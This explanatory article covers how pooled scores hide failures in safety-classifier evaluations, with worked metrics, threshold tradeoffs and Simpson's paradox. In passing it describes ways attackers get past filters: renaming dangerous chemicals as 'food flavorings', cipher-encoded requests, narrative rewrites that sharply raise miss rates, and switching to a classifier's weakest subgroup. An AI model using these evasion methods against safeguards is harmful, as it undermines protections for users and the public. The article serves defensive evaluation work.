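# How pooled scores hide failures in jailbreak and misuse classifier evaluations

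## What safety classifiers do and how they are scored

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that labels a prompt or reply as harmful or harmless. Companies run safety classifiers alongside their chatbots and AI agents to keep users from getting help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm. Developers also train chatbots to refuse such requests, but this training does not hold up well against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the refusals.

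Researchers test a classifier on prompts or replies with known correct labels and usually summarize the results in one score. The test set is often a mixture of older datasets. A classifier can score high on such a mixture and still miss most attacks of one kind or do badly in one language.

### The kinds of classifier

A prompt filter checks what the user has typed before the chatbot answers. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, illustrate the job with a question about learning the guitar, which should pass, and a question about building a bomb, which should not. The filters they tested are language models. Each one receives a safety policy and the conversation, and produces a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Behind the word there is a score. A language model computes a number z for every word it might produce next, and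 Liu and colleagues turn the two relevant numbers into a probability:

score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

Liu and colleagues found that most of the safety classifiers they tested were overconfident, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten prompts with that score are harmful.

A reply filter checks what the chatbot writes, because some harm only appears there. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an innocent question about a pesticide's toxicity whose answer turns, after several paragraphs, into a recipe for poison. Many recent reply filters work while the chatbot is still writing. The filter in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels every token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears, and the one in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) rechecks the answer at the end of each sentence. Other filters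 check the prompt and reply together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic after attackers got past separate prompt and reply filters, for instance by having the chatbot refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings".

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while it processes text. Suppose a user pastes a million words of code into a chat and, somewhere in the middle, asks for help breaking into a server. Checking all of that with a second language model takes a lot of computation, but the chatbot has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost none. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes detected cyber misuse about as well as a full language model at less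 than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now uses such probes in its Gemini products. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) gives a new harm score at every token, both for the user's requests and for an AI agent's actions.

An operator can also ask a general chat model to judge, for example, whether an email contains a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in material an AI system will process. This takes no training, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the same set of prompts with four different instructions. With the plainest instruction, the model caught 11% of the planted injections and flagged 1.4% of the harmless prompts. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% and flagged 18.9%.

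Operators often combine classifiers. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the remaining prompts, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

### Graders

A grader is an automated judge that decides whether a jailbreak attempt succeeded. It runs after the attempt, so it does not protect anyone. A researcher may try a new jailbreak thousands of times and needs to know how often it worked without reading every reply. In the set-up that Mu (2026) describes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, the attack rewrites a plain harmful question as a disguised prompt, the chatbot replies to that prompt, and the grader receives the plain question and the reply. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the grader counts as successes.

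The earliest graders counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. Later ones look at the content. The grader in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) scores a reply by how much useful information it gives on the forbidden request, so a willing but empty answer scores low. A reply filter and a grader can therefore give different results for the same text and both be correct. For example, an abusive rant that never answers the question should set off the filter, but it is not a successful jailbreak. The names HarmBench and StrongREJECT each refer to both a grader and a set of harmful requests. Graders also make errors, which directly affect the attack success rate.

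### From the two-by-two table to the metrics

Suppose a prompt filter gives ten prompts the scores below. The reference label is the one the tester treats as true, usually a majority vote of human annotators, who can be wrong.

| Prompt | Reference label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How do I build a bomb? | harmful | 0.95 |
| Write a program that steals saved passwords. | harmful | 0.85 |
| Write a film scene where a chemist explains, step by step, how to make nerve gas. | harmful | 0.60 |
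| The bomb question again, written in a cipher | harmful | 0.30 |
| How did hackers get into Equifax in 2017? | harmless | 0.75 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | harmless | 0.55 |
| Which cleaning products should I never mix? | harmless | 0.25 |
| Who won the 1998 World Cup? | harmless | 0.15 |
| Translate this menu into French. | harmless | 0.10 |
| How do I learn to play the guitar? | harmless | 0.05 |

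If the filter flags everything above 0.5, the results fit into a two-by-two table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless | 2 | 4 |

The usual metrics all come from these four counts.

| Metric | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (in medicine, sensitivity) | share of harmful items that the classifier flags | 3/4 = 75% |
| False-positive rate (one minus specificity) | share of harmless items that the classifier flags | 2/6 = 33% |
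| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | 3/5 = 60% |
| Accuracy | share of all items with the right label | 7/10 = 70% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 67% |

Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the two-by-two table. The other three use both rows, so they depend on how many harmful and harmless items the tester included. If the test had 60 harmless prompts instead of six, the filter would raise 20 false alarms at the same false-positive rate. Precision would fall from 60% to 13% and F1 from 67% to 22%, although the filter had not changed.

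*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 classifiers on 79,331 items, about 55% of them harmful. It ranked the classifiers by recall, on the grounds that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. Qwen Guard came first, with a recall of 84%, a precision of 69% and an F1 of 76%. The results tables omit the false-positive rate, but these figures imply that it was 46%, so Qwen Guard flagged nearly half of the harmless items. A program that flagged everything would reach a recall of 100%, which is why recall alone cannot rank classifiers. That program would also reach an F1 of 71% on this benchmark, only five points below Qwen Guard's.

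AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the scores instead of the flags. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. The four harmful and six harmless prompts make 24 pairs. The harmful prompts at 0.95 and 0.85 score above all six harmless ones, the prompt at 0.60 scores above five, and the prompt at 0.30 scores above four. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

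When a classifier outputs only yes or no, its AUROC equals (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2, so it adds no information beyond those two rates. For Qwen Guard, this formula gives 0.69, the AUROC that Harsh and colleagues list.

### The threshold

The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags an item. In the ten-prompt example it was 0.5, but the operator can set it anywhere:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
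|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 50% | 57% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 67% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. F1 can hide this tradeoff completely. It is the same at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, although at 0.8 the filter misses half of the harmful prompts and flags no harmless ones. Fomin's figures show the same tradeoff at full scale. Raising a probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered its false-positive rate from 6.8% to 3.7% and its recall on jailbreaks from 71.2% to 59.5%. A chat model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the operator can only try another instruction.

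The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare among the prompts that Gemini receives. They gave a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question less than half the weight of a miss. They then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial run. Both rates are far below the 33% in the toy example and the 46% for Qwen Guard. A classifier's benchmark score at one threshold can be a poor guide to how it performs at another.

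### How researchers put a benchmark together

Few teams write a whole test set from scratch. They join existing datasets, some with harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompt injections and some with ordinary prompts. Fomin joined 18, for a total of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. A selection gives an idea of the mixture:

| Dataset | Content | Items | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 400 | 100% |
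| AdvBench | harmful requests | 520 | 100% |
| WildJailbreak | jailbreaks | 2,210 | 91% |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks, role-play and ordinary prompts | 5,000 | 40% |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 10,114 | 100% |
| BIPIA | injections in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% |
| Enron | office emails | 10,000 | 0% |
| Dolly | ordinary instructions | 10,000 | 0% |

Fomin capped most of the datasets at 10,000 items, but the largest is still more than 37 times the size of the smallest. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Recall requires harmful items, a false-positive rate requires harmless ones, and AUROC requires both, which is one practical reason to pool the datasets.

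Whoever assembles a benchmark largely decides its balance of harmful and harmless items. Fomin's version of BIPIA is 95% malicious. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, uses 778 harmless items from BIPIA, set against 60 attacks of one type and 150 of another. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, 67,521 of the 79,331 items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with automatic toxicity scores, and 103 come from HarmBench. All the harmless items come from RealToxicityPrompts, so the 46% false-positive rate was measured on only one kind of text.

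A subgroup is a part of the test set that the tester defines in advance, such as one attack form, harm category, language or source dataset. A pooled score is a metric computed over all items, so large subgroups count for more. A macro average is the mean of the subgroup scores, so every subgroup counts equally. Fomin reports both for a probe that was repeatedly trained with one dataset left out and then tested on that dataset. The pooled accuracy is 81.8% and the macro average over datasets is 80.6%. Fomin reasonably takes the small difference as a sign that the big datasets do not dominate the result, but neither average shows that accuracy on single datasets ranges from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly.

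A single score over such a mixture measures how well the classifier did on those items, in those proportions, at that threshold. It would be a good forecast of performance in use if the classifier met the same mix there. But attackers choose what they send, and an attacker who finds one kind of prompt that gets through can send only that kind.

Lenin and colleagues had to choose a rule for when their reply filter stops an answer. Some candidate rules required a long run of suspicious tokens. These did well on benchmarks with long harmful replies but could never stop a harmful reply of one to three tokens. Such short replies are so rare in most test sets that the overall F1 would not reveal this failure. The team chose a rule that can also stop an answer on a single token if that token scores at least 0.975.

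Which of two classifiers scores higher can also depend on the mix of test data. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a classifier that applies whatever written policy the operator supplies, with the general model gpt-5-thinking. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, the classifier has the higher F1, 82.9% against 79.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of user queries to an open-source chatbot, the general model leads by 81.0% to 79.3%. The report lists the two results separately, but if they were averaged into one score, the winner would depend on how much weight each dataset received.

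## How an average conceals a failing subgroup

Pooled recall is the average of the subgroup recalls, weighted by the number of harmful items in each subgroup. A small subgroup therefore has little effect on the score, however badly the classifier does on it.

### The weighted average

Suppose a test set has N harmful items, and n_g of them belong to subgroup g. If the classifier's recall on that subgroup is r_g, it catches n_g × r_g of them. Adding up the catches and dividing by N gives

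pooled recall = Σ (n_g / N) × r_g = Σ w_g × r_g

where w_g is the subgroup's share of the harmful items. Each r_g lies between 0 and 1, so a subgroup with share w can move the pooled recall by at most w. The false-positive rate works the same way, with shares of the harmless items.

In the following test, the disguised requests might be written in a cipher or wrapped in a story.

| Subgroup | Prompts | Labelled correctly | Number correct |
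|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8,000 | 99% | 7,920 |
| Harmful, plain | 1,900 | 95% | 1,805 |
| Harmful, disguised | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The classifier labels 9,745 of the 10,000 prompts correctly, for an accuracy of 97.5%. It catches 1,825 of the 2,000 harmful ones, for a recall of 91.3%, and its F1 is 93.5%. All three figures are high even though the classifier misses four out of five disguised requests. The macro average of recall over the two groups of harmful prompts, disguised and undisguised, is 57.5%.

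The disguised requests are 5% of the harmful prompts and 1% of all prompts. The classifier's recall would be 95.3% if it caught all of them and still 90.3% if it missed them all. Its accuracy would differ by only one percentage point between the two cases.

A small gain on a large subgroup can also cancel a large loss on a small one. A new version that catches 96% of the plain requests and 1% of the disguised ones would catch 1,824 + 1 = 1,825 harmful prompts, the same total as before. A developer who tracked only the pooled recall would not see that the new version has lost almost all ability to detect disguised requests.

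The identity also shows how little a pooled score guarantees about small subgroups. If pooled recall is R, the classifier misses a share 1 − R of the harmful items, and all of those misses could fall in one subgroup. Recall on a subgroup that makes up a share w of the harmful items could then be as low as 1 − (1 − R)/w, or zero if w is no larger than 1 − R. For example, a classifier with 95% pooled recall could miss half of a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the harmful items, or all of one that makes up a twentieth.

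### Fourteen classifiers on one pooled benchmark

The benchmark of Harsh and colleagues is a much more lopsided mixture than this example. It pools four datasets, and the 14 classifiers' recalls on the whole range from 84% for Qwen Guard to 16% for MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech detector. The table gives the recalls of four of the classifiers by source:

| Source | Share of all items | Share of harmful items | Qwen Guard | Nemotron Safety | EthicalEye | Llama Guard |
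|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 85.1% | 72.8% | 80% | 73% | 71% | 22% |
| BeaverTails | 14.6% | 26.6% | 95% | 88% | 31% | 63% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.2% | 0.4% | 55% | 100% | 23% | 93% |
| HarmBench | 0.1% | 0.2% | 100% | 99% | 7% | 92% |
| Pooled recall | | | 84% | 77% | 60% | 33% |
| Mean of the four sources | | | 82% | 90% | 33% | 68% |

Qwen Guard has the highest pooled recall, but it missed 70 of the 154 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT. Only three of the other 13 classifiers did worse on that source, and five caught every request. Catching all 154 would have raised Qwen Guard's pooled recall by 0.16 percentage points. Harsh and colleagues note this low recall and suggest a dataset-specific bias. They also conclude that the classifiers' rankings are consistent across sources, which is hard to reconcile with the StrongREJECT results.

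EthicalEye ranks eighth by pooled recall and Llama Guard ranks twelfth, with 33%. EthicalEye does well on toxic web text, which makes up most of the benchmark, but catches only 7% of the HarmBench requests and 23% of those from StrongREJECT. Llama Guard catches more than 90% of each. An operator who wants to block requests for dangerous help from a chatbot would therefore do much better with Llama Guard.

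The category results help explain this. Averaged over the 14 classifiers, recall is highest on suicide and self-harm (78%) and violence (71%), and lowest on profanity (51%) and threats (43%). Individual classifiers vary far more across categories. EthicalEye catches 92% of the profanity and 19% of the violence, while Llama Guard catches 12% of the profanity and 81% of the violence. Some of this variation reflects policy rather than ability. Llama Guard's list of hazards has no category for profanity, so it isn't designed to flag swearing. A low score on a subgroup can mean that the classifier fails to recognise the harm, or that its developers did not count the content as harmful.

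Suicide and self-harm is the smallest category, with 173 items, about 0.4% of the harmful total. EthicalEye misses 58% of the items in this category, but those misses lower its pooled recall by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

Macro averages avoid this problem but depend on how the tester divides the data. Nemotron Safety ranks first and Qwen Guard sixth by the mean over the four sources. Qwen Guard is first again by the mean over the eight harm categories, with 85% against Nemotron Safety's 80%, although the predictions are the same. Qwen Guard's lead also depends on how the tester reads its labels. The model can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag. If they had counted it as a pass, Qwen Guard's pooled recall would have been 47%, putting it in tenth place.

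### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

Accuracy averages over harmful and harmless items, so it can also hide which kind of error a model makes. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave general language models and safety classifiers the same items from seven safety benchmarks, about 200 from each, half of them harmful. Two of the general models came out close together in accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
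|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |

The miss rate is one minus recall. On a balanced test, accuracy is one minus the mean of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, so it depends only on their sum. Gemma-2-9B flags more than a quarter of the harmless items, and gpt-4.1-mini misses a quarter of the harmful ones. As chatbot filters, Gemma-2-9B would annoy many users, and gpt-4.1-mini would let through three times as much harmful content as Gemma-2-9B.

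Hu also points to a more extreme pair of models, whose accuracies differ more. Llama-3.1-8B (54% accuracy) flags 85% of the harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B (68% accuracy) misses 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B's miss rate is itself an average of very different results. The model misses 94% of the harmful items from BeaverTails but 16% of those from XSTest, which contains prompts designed to provoke needless refusals and harmful counterparts to them.

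Whether a model flags too much or too little can depend on the wording of the question. Hu asked each model to choose between option A, which flags the item, and option B, which does not. When Hu swapped the two letters, Gemma-2-9B went from flagging too much to flagging too little on two of the three benchmarks where Hu tried the swap. The figures in the table therefore describe the models with one prompt.

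### Which weights are right

Every average gives each subgroup a weight, and the pooled score takes its weights from the sizes of the datasets. For an operator, what matters is the harm that the classifier's errors will cause in use:

expected loss per prompt = Σ (traffic share × cost of a miss × miss rate)

The sum runs over the harmful subgroups. False alarms add a similar term for each harmless subgroup, with the false-positive rate in place of the miss rate. Ranking classifiers by pooled recall is equivalent to ranking them by expected loss from misses if harmful traffic has the same mix of subgroups as the test set and every miss does the same amount of harm. Neither condition is likely to hold for a benchmark assembled from whatever datasets were available.

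Suppose a missed disguised request does ten times as much harm as a missed plain one, because people who take the trouble to disguise a request are more likely to act on the answer. In the test of 10,000 prompts, the 95 plain misses then do 95 units of harm and the 80 disguised misses do 800. Disguised requests account for 89% of the harm from misses, although they are 5% of the harmful prompts.

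No test can establish how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which studies filters that keep planted documents out of an AI system's search results, calls this ratio a "governance input" and tries values from 1 to 20. It also penalizes sending an item to a human, since otherwise the best policy would be to send everything.

The best model can depend on how much of the traffic is harmful and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With Hu's error rates, if the two errors are equally bad, gpt-4.1-mini has a lower expected loss than Gemma-2-9B unless more than 55% of the traffic is harmful. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Gemma-2-9B is better once the harmful share exceeds 11%.

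Hu compares the study's six open models in the same way. When 1% of the content is harmful, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected loss of the six, even if a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm. With that weighting, its loss is 0.15 per item, mostly from false alarms, which is worse than the 0.10 from letting everything through. OLMo-2-7B would be better than no filter only if a miss were weighted more than 21 times as heavily as a false alarm.

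### The case for weighting by traffic

The pooled score makes most sense for harmless prompts. Ordinary users do not change what they ask in order to set off a filter, so last month's traffic is a fairly good guide to next month's. If most of a chatbot's users ask for help with code, a false alarm rate of 1% on coding questions affects far more people than a rate of 10% on questions about the history of nerve gas. An operator with a limit on false alarms needs the pooled rate over all traffic.

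Estimating precision also requires realistic numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose the classifier in the example runs on a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, with the same pooled recall and false-positive rate. It catches about 913 harmful prompts and flags 9,990 harmless ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct. Human reviewers would read about eleven false alarms for every real attack caught, a workload that the macro recall of 57.5% does not predict.

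Kramár and colleagues weighted the errors of their Gemini probes according to these priorities. Their overall score is a weighted average of the error rates on nine test sets, with by far the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. (The formula gives those false alarms a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5, but the totals in the results table match a weight of 2 for misses, so the calculations here use 2.) They chose the weights deliberately rather than letting arbitrary dataset sizes set them, as pooling does.

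A weighted average can hide a failing subgroup. One probe missed 88% of the attacks in very long prompts, but its overall error was only 3.5%. With a miss weight of 2, long attacks make up less than 2% of the total weight, so missing all of them would add less than two points to the overall error. Another probe caught every long attack but had a higher overall error of 4.5%, mainly because it flagged 6.5% of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues list all nine error rates for each probe, so the problem is easy to find. The probe they selected missed 3% of the long attacks.

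### When attackers choose the traffic

The argument for weighting subgroups by their share of traffic is much weaker for harmful prompts, because attackers can switch to whatever gets through and tell others about it. The traffic shares then depend on the classifier's weaknesses.

If a share q of the harmful requests is disguised, recall in the worked example is 95% − 75% × q. Recall is 91.3% at the test set's q of 5%, 57.5% at q = 50% (the same as the macro average), and 20% at q = 100%. If everyone sending the 2,000 harmful requests learned the disguise, the same classifier would miss 1,600 requests instead of 175.

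A weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. Whatever mix of subgroups attackers choose, their expected harm per request is therefore at most the highest product of miss rate and harm per missed request in any subgroup. They can reach that maximum by using only that subgroup, so it determines the expected harm when attackers can choose freely.

Missing 90% of profanity may do less damage than missing 10% of requests for help with a biological weapon. The subgroup with the lowest recall is therefore the weakest only if misses in all subgroups are about equally harmful.

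Kramár and colleagues tested how much attackers could gain by rewriting their requests. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each short cyberattack request into a narrative containing the same request, and used an automated judge to check that the reply was still harmful. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of the original requests and 42.5% of the narratives. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, the miss rate rose from 8.6% to 20.7%. A single rewrite worked about as well as repeatedly revising the prompt in response to feedback, so attackers would not need much skill to find this weakness.

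Results for plain requests can also mislead in tests of chatbots themselves. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on harmful requests, both in their original form and rewritten with known jailbreaks. Of the eleven harm categories, violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe replies to plain requests, at 1.6%. With jailbreaks, its rate rose to 16.7%, close to the 17.7% for sexual content, which had the highest rate on plain requests.

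Across all models and categories, the rate of unsafe replies rose by 7.6 percentage points, from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack. This average describes hardly any of the models. The mean gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies a mean close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues note that these models could be robust, but may also have failed to understand the rewritten prompts or refused them merely because they looked like jailbreaks. Results can be just as uneven across categories. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found that the ranking of chatbots by unsafe replies changed from one harm category to another in a Chinese benchmark of adversarial questions.

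Many attackers either don't know about the weakness or can't exploit it easily, contrary to what the worst-subgroup argument assumes. Some will try one plain request and give up. A disguise that gets past the filter may also keep the chatbot from interpreting the request correctly, making its answer useless. Operators can ban accounts after repeated attempts. A simple compromise is to assume that some attackers will move to the weakest subgroup and the rest will carry on as before. If 20% of them move in the worked example, recall falls to 0.8 × 91.3% + 0.2 × 20% = 77%. The 20% is a guess, but omitting this adjustment assumes that no attackers will move.

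No one seeks out the harmless prompts that a classifier flags most often, so the subgroup with the highest false-positive rate does not determine the total number of false alarms. That rate can still matter, because if a filter blocks most harmless questions in one language, the people who speak it cannot use the chatbot, even if they send only a small part of the traffic.

### Pooled, macro, geometric-mean and minimum scores

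These considerations lead to several ways of summing up the same subgroup results. For the recalls of 95% and 20% in the worked example, they give very different numbers:

| Summary | Recall | How it treats a failing subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 91.3% | counts it by its share of the harmful test items |
| Macro average | 57.5% | counts it as much as any other subgroup, but lets good results elsewhere make up for it |
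| Geometric mean | 43.6% | penalises it more heavily the closer its recall is to zero |
| Minimum | 20.0% | ignores all the other subgroups |

The geometric mean of k scores is the k-th root of their product, here √(0.95 × 0.20). It belongs with the macro average and the minimum to one family, the power means:

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + x_k^p) / k)^(1/p)

The power mean of the subgroup scores equals the macro average when p = 1. It tends to the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and to the minimum score as p goes to minus infinity. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest subgroup.

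The same formula can average miss rates, and a larger p gives the worst group more influence. For miss rates of 5% and 80%, the result is 42.5% at p = 1 and 56.7% at p = 2, and it approaches the maximum of 80% as p grows. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) derives this version, with p of at least 1, from axioms about how to combine the losses of different groups. The axioms don't determine p, so someone still has to decide how much the worst group should count.

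*AILuminate* (2025), an MLCommons benchmark of chatbot safety, pools the replies from all harm categories into one overall grade. The grade depends on the chatbot's rate of unsafe replies divided by that of a reference system, and a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 counts as "Good". Suppose there are eleven equally large categories and the reference system has the same rate of unsafe replies in each. A chatbot that matches the reference in ten categories and has five times its rate in the eleventh gets an overall ratio of 15/11, or 1.36, which is a "Good". In the eleventh category alone it would get a "Poor", the lowest grade. The benchmark also publishes a grade for each category, so a reader who checks those can see the failure.

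Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, used a geometric mean to compare their own classifier with 34 others. They sorted 44 datasets into 19 groups. For each dataset they took the harmonic mean (the power mean with p = −1) of recall and one minus the false-positive rate, or only one of the two if the dataset had no harmful or no harmless items. A second harmonic mean combined the datasets in a group, and the final score was the geometric mean over the 19 groups. They published the group scores of seven classifiers, from which the arithmetic mean and the minimum follow:

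| Classifier | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 0.810 | 0.764 | 0.157 |
| SingGuard-2B | 0.777 | 0.755 | 0.394 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.763 | 0.743 | 0.326 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.192 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 0.758 | 0.738 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.108 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 0.769 | 0.720 | 0.135 |

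Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B ranks second by the arithmetic mean, sixth by the geometric mean and last by the minimum. OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 ranks last by the arithmetic mean, fifth by the geometric mean and first by the minimum. Most of Qwen3Guard's fall comes from one group, RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts and replies, where it scores 0.108. If it had scored 0.401 there, as OpenGuardrails did, its geometric mean would be 0.778, the highest in the table.

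RTP-LX is the weakest group for six of the seven classifiers, in large part because of false alarms, so this low score is not evidence of an opening for attackers. On its Russian replies, the median false-positive rate of all the classifiers in the study is 90.5%. Its English replies include only 26 harmless examples, so errors on a few of them can change the result. The worst-subgroup argument applies to misses, but a score that mixes misses with false alarms can be low for either reason. Even with recall alone, the lowest score among many small subgroups can be low by chance.

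The geometric mean has another weakness near zero. Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M, a small detector made for prompt injections and jailbreaks, scores 0.0006 because it catches almost nothing in some groups. That score is a fair warning to anyone who wants a general filter, but it doesn't measure how well the detector catches the attacks it was made for. A single zero would make the whole score zero. WildGuard, another classifier, has no result for one dataset, and Oblakov and colleagues left that dataset out of the average. Counting the missing result as zero would have lowered WildGuard's overall score from 0.62 to 0.

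The choice of groups affects all of these scores except the pooled one. Oblakov and colleagues wrote three of the 19 groups themselves and used them while developing HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Without those three groups, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's geometric mean falls from 0.743 to 0.715, and it drops from third place to fifth.

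## When the pooled ranking reverses: Simpson's paradox and AUROC

In the rankings so far, a classifier that changed rank was better than its rivals in some subgroups and worse in others. A pooled score can also rank a classifier below a rival that it beats in every subgroup. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

### Better on both kinds of request, worse overall

Suppose two teams each test their own classifier on their own set of 1,000 harmful requests:

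| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 95% of 900 | 97% of 200 |
| Jailbreaks | 40% of 100 | 50% of 800 |
| Pooled recall | 89.5% | 59.4% |

Classifier B catches a larger share of both kinds of request than classifier A, yet its pooled recall is 30 points lower. Both classifiers catch a much larger share of direct requests than of jailbreaks, and direct requests make up 90% of A's test set but only 20% of B's. With the same subgroup recalls, B would score 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 50% = 92.3% on A's test set, above A's 89.5%. A would score 51% on B's test set.

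The statisticians Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed the effect by 1903. Colin Blyth named it in 1972 after Edward Simpson, who had discussed it in a 1951 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives Simpson's example, a treatment that 40 of 52 patients received. Half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the untreated ones. But treated men did better than untreated men (8 of 13, against 4 of 7), and treated women did better than untreated women (12 of 27, against 2 of 5). The benefit disappears in the pooled data because women, who recovered less often than men with or without the treatment, made up most of the treated group but a minority of the untreated one. Early Covid-19 figures show a full reversal. The share of cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

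A pooled rate lies between the lowest and highest subgroup rates. If B's recall on its worst subgroup were higher than A's on its best, A could not have the higher pooled recall, whatever mix of subgroups each was tested on. Safety classifiers rarely differ that much, but recall can differ greatly between plain requests and jailbreaks, so a reversal is usually possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reversals occurred less than 3% of the time in simulations with random tables. That figure may be too low for safety benchmarks, whose subgroups differ greatly in size and difficulty.

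### Why recall cannot reverse on the same items

The reversal in the example depends on the two test sets being different. Suppose instead that both classifiers run on the same items, and let w_g be subgroup g's share of the harmful ones. If the classifiers' recalls on that subgroup are a_g and b_g, then

B's pooled recall − A's pooled recall = Σ w_g × b_g − Σ w_g × a_g = Σ w_g × (b_g − a_g)

If B is at least as good as A in every subgroup, no term in the last sum is negative, so B's pooled recall cannot be lower. If B is also better in at least one subgroup that contains harmful items, its pooled recall is higher. The same proof works for the false-positive rate, with shares of the harmless items as weights, and for accuracy, with shares of all items. The proof fails for the two teams' results because A and B have different weights there, so the two sums do not combine into one.

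The proof only covers a classifier that leads in every subgroup. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, EthicalEye and Llama Guard ran on the same items, but EthicalEye came out ahead because each was better on some of the sources.

The proof also assumes that each classifier uses the same threshold in every subgroup and in the pooled data. Many researchers report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%. If they set a separate threshold to reach that rate in each subgroup and in the pooled data, the pooled recall is no longer an average of the subgroup recalls, and the ranking of the classifiers can reverse.

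A pooled odds ratio can understate an improvement even when both classifiers are tested on the same items. Suppose classifier A catches 90% of the attacks in one subgroup and 10% in another of the same size, while classifier B catches 97.8% and 35.7%. B's odds of catching an attack are five times A's in each subgroup. In the pooled data, B catches 66.8% and A catches 50%, so B still ranks higher, but its odds are only twice A's.

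### How reversals arise in practice

A reversal can occur when someone compiles a table by copying each classifier's recall from the paper that introduced it. Two papers that use the same datasets will still have different mixtures if one team caps the largest dataset at 1,000 items and the other uses all of it.

Updating a test set can have the same effect. Suppose A is last year's classifier, B is this year's, and the developer has added many new jailbreaks to the test set since A was tested. Recall appears to have dropped from 89.5% to 59.4%, although B is better on both kinds of request. Running A on the new test set would reveal the improvement, because A's recall would be only 51%, compared with 59.4% for B.

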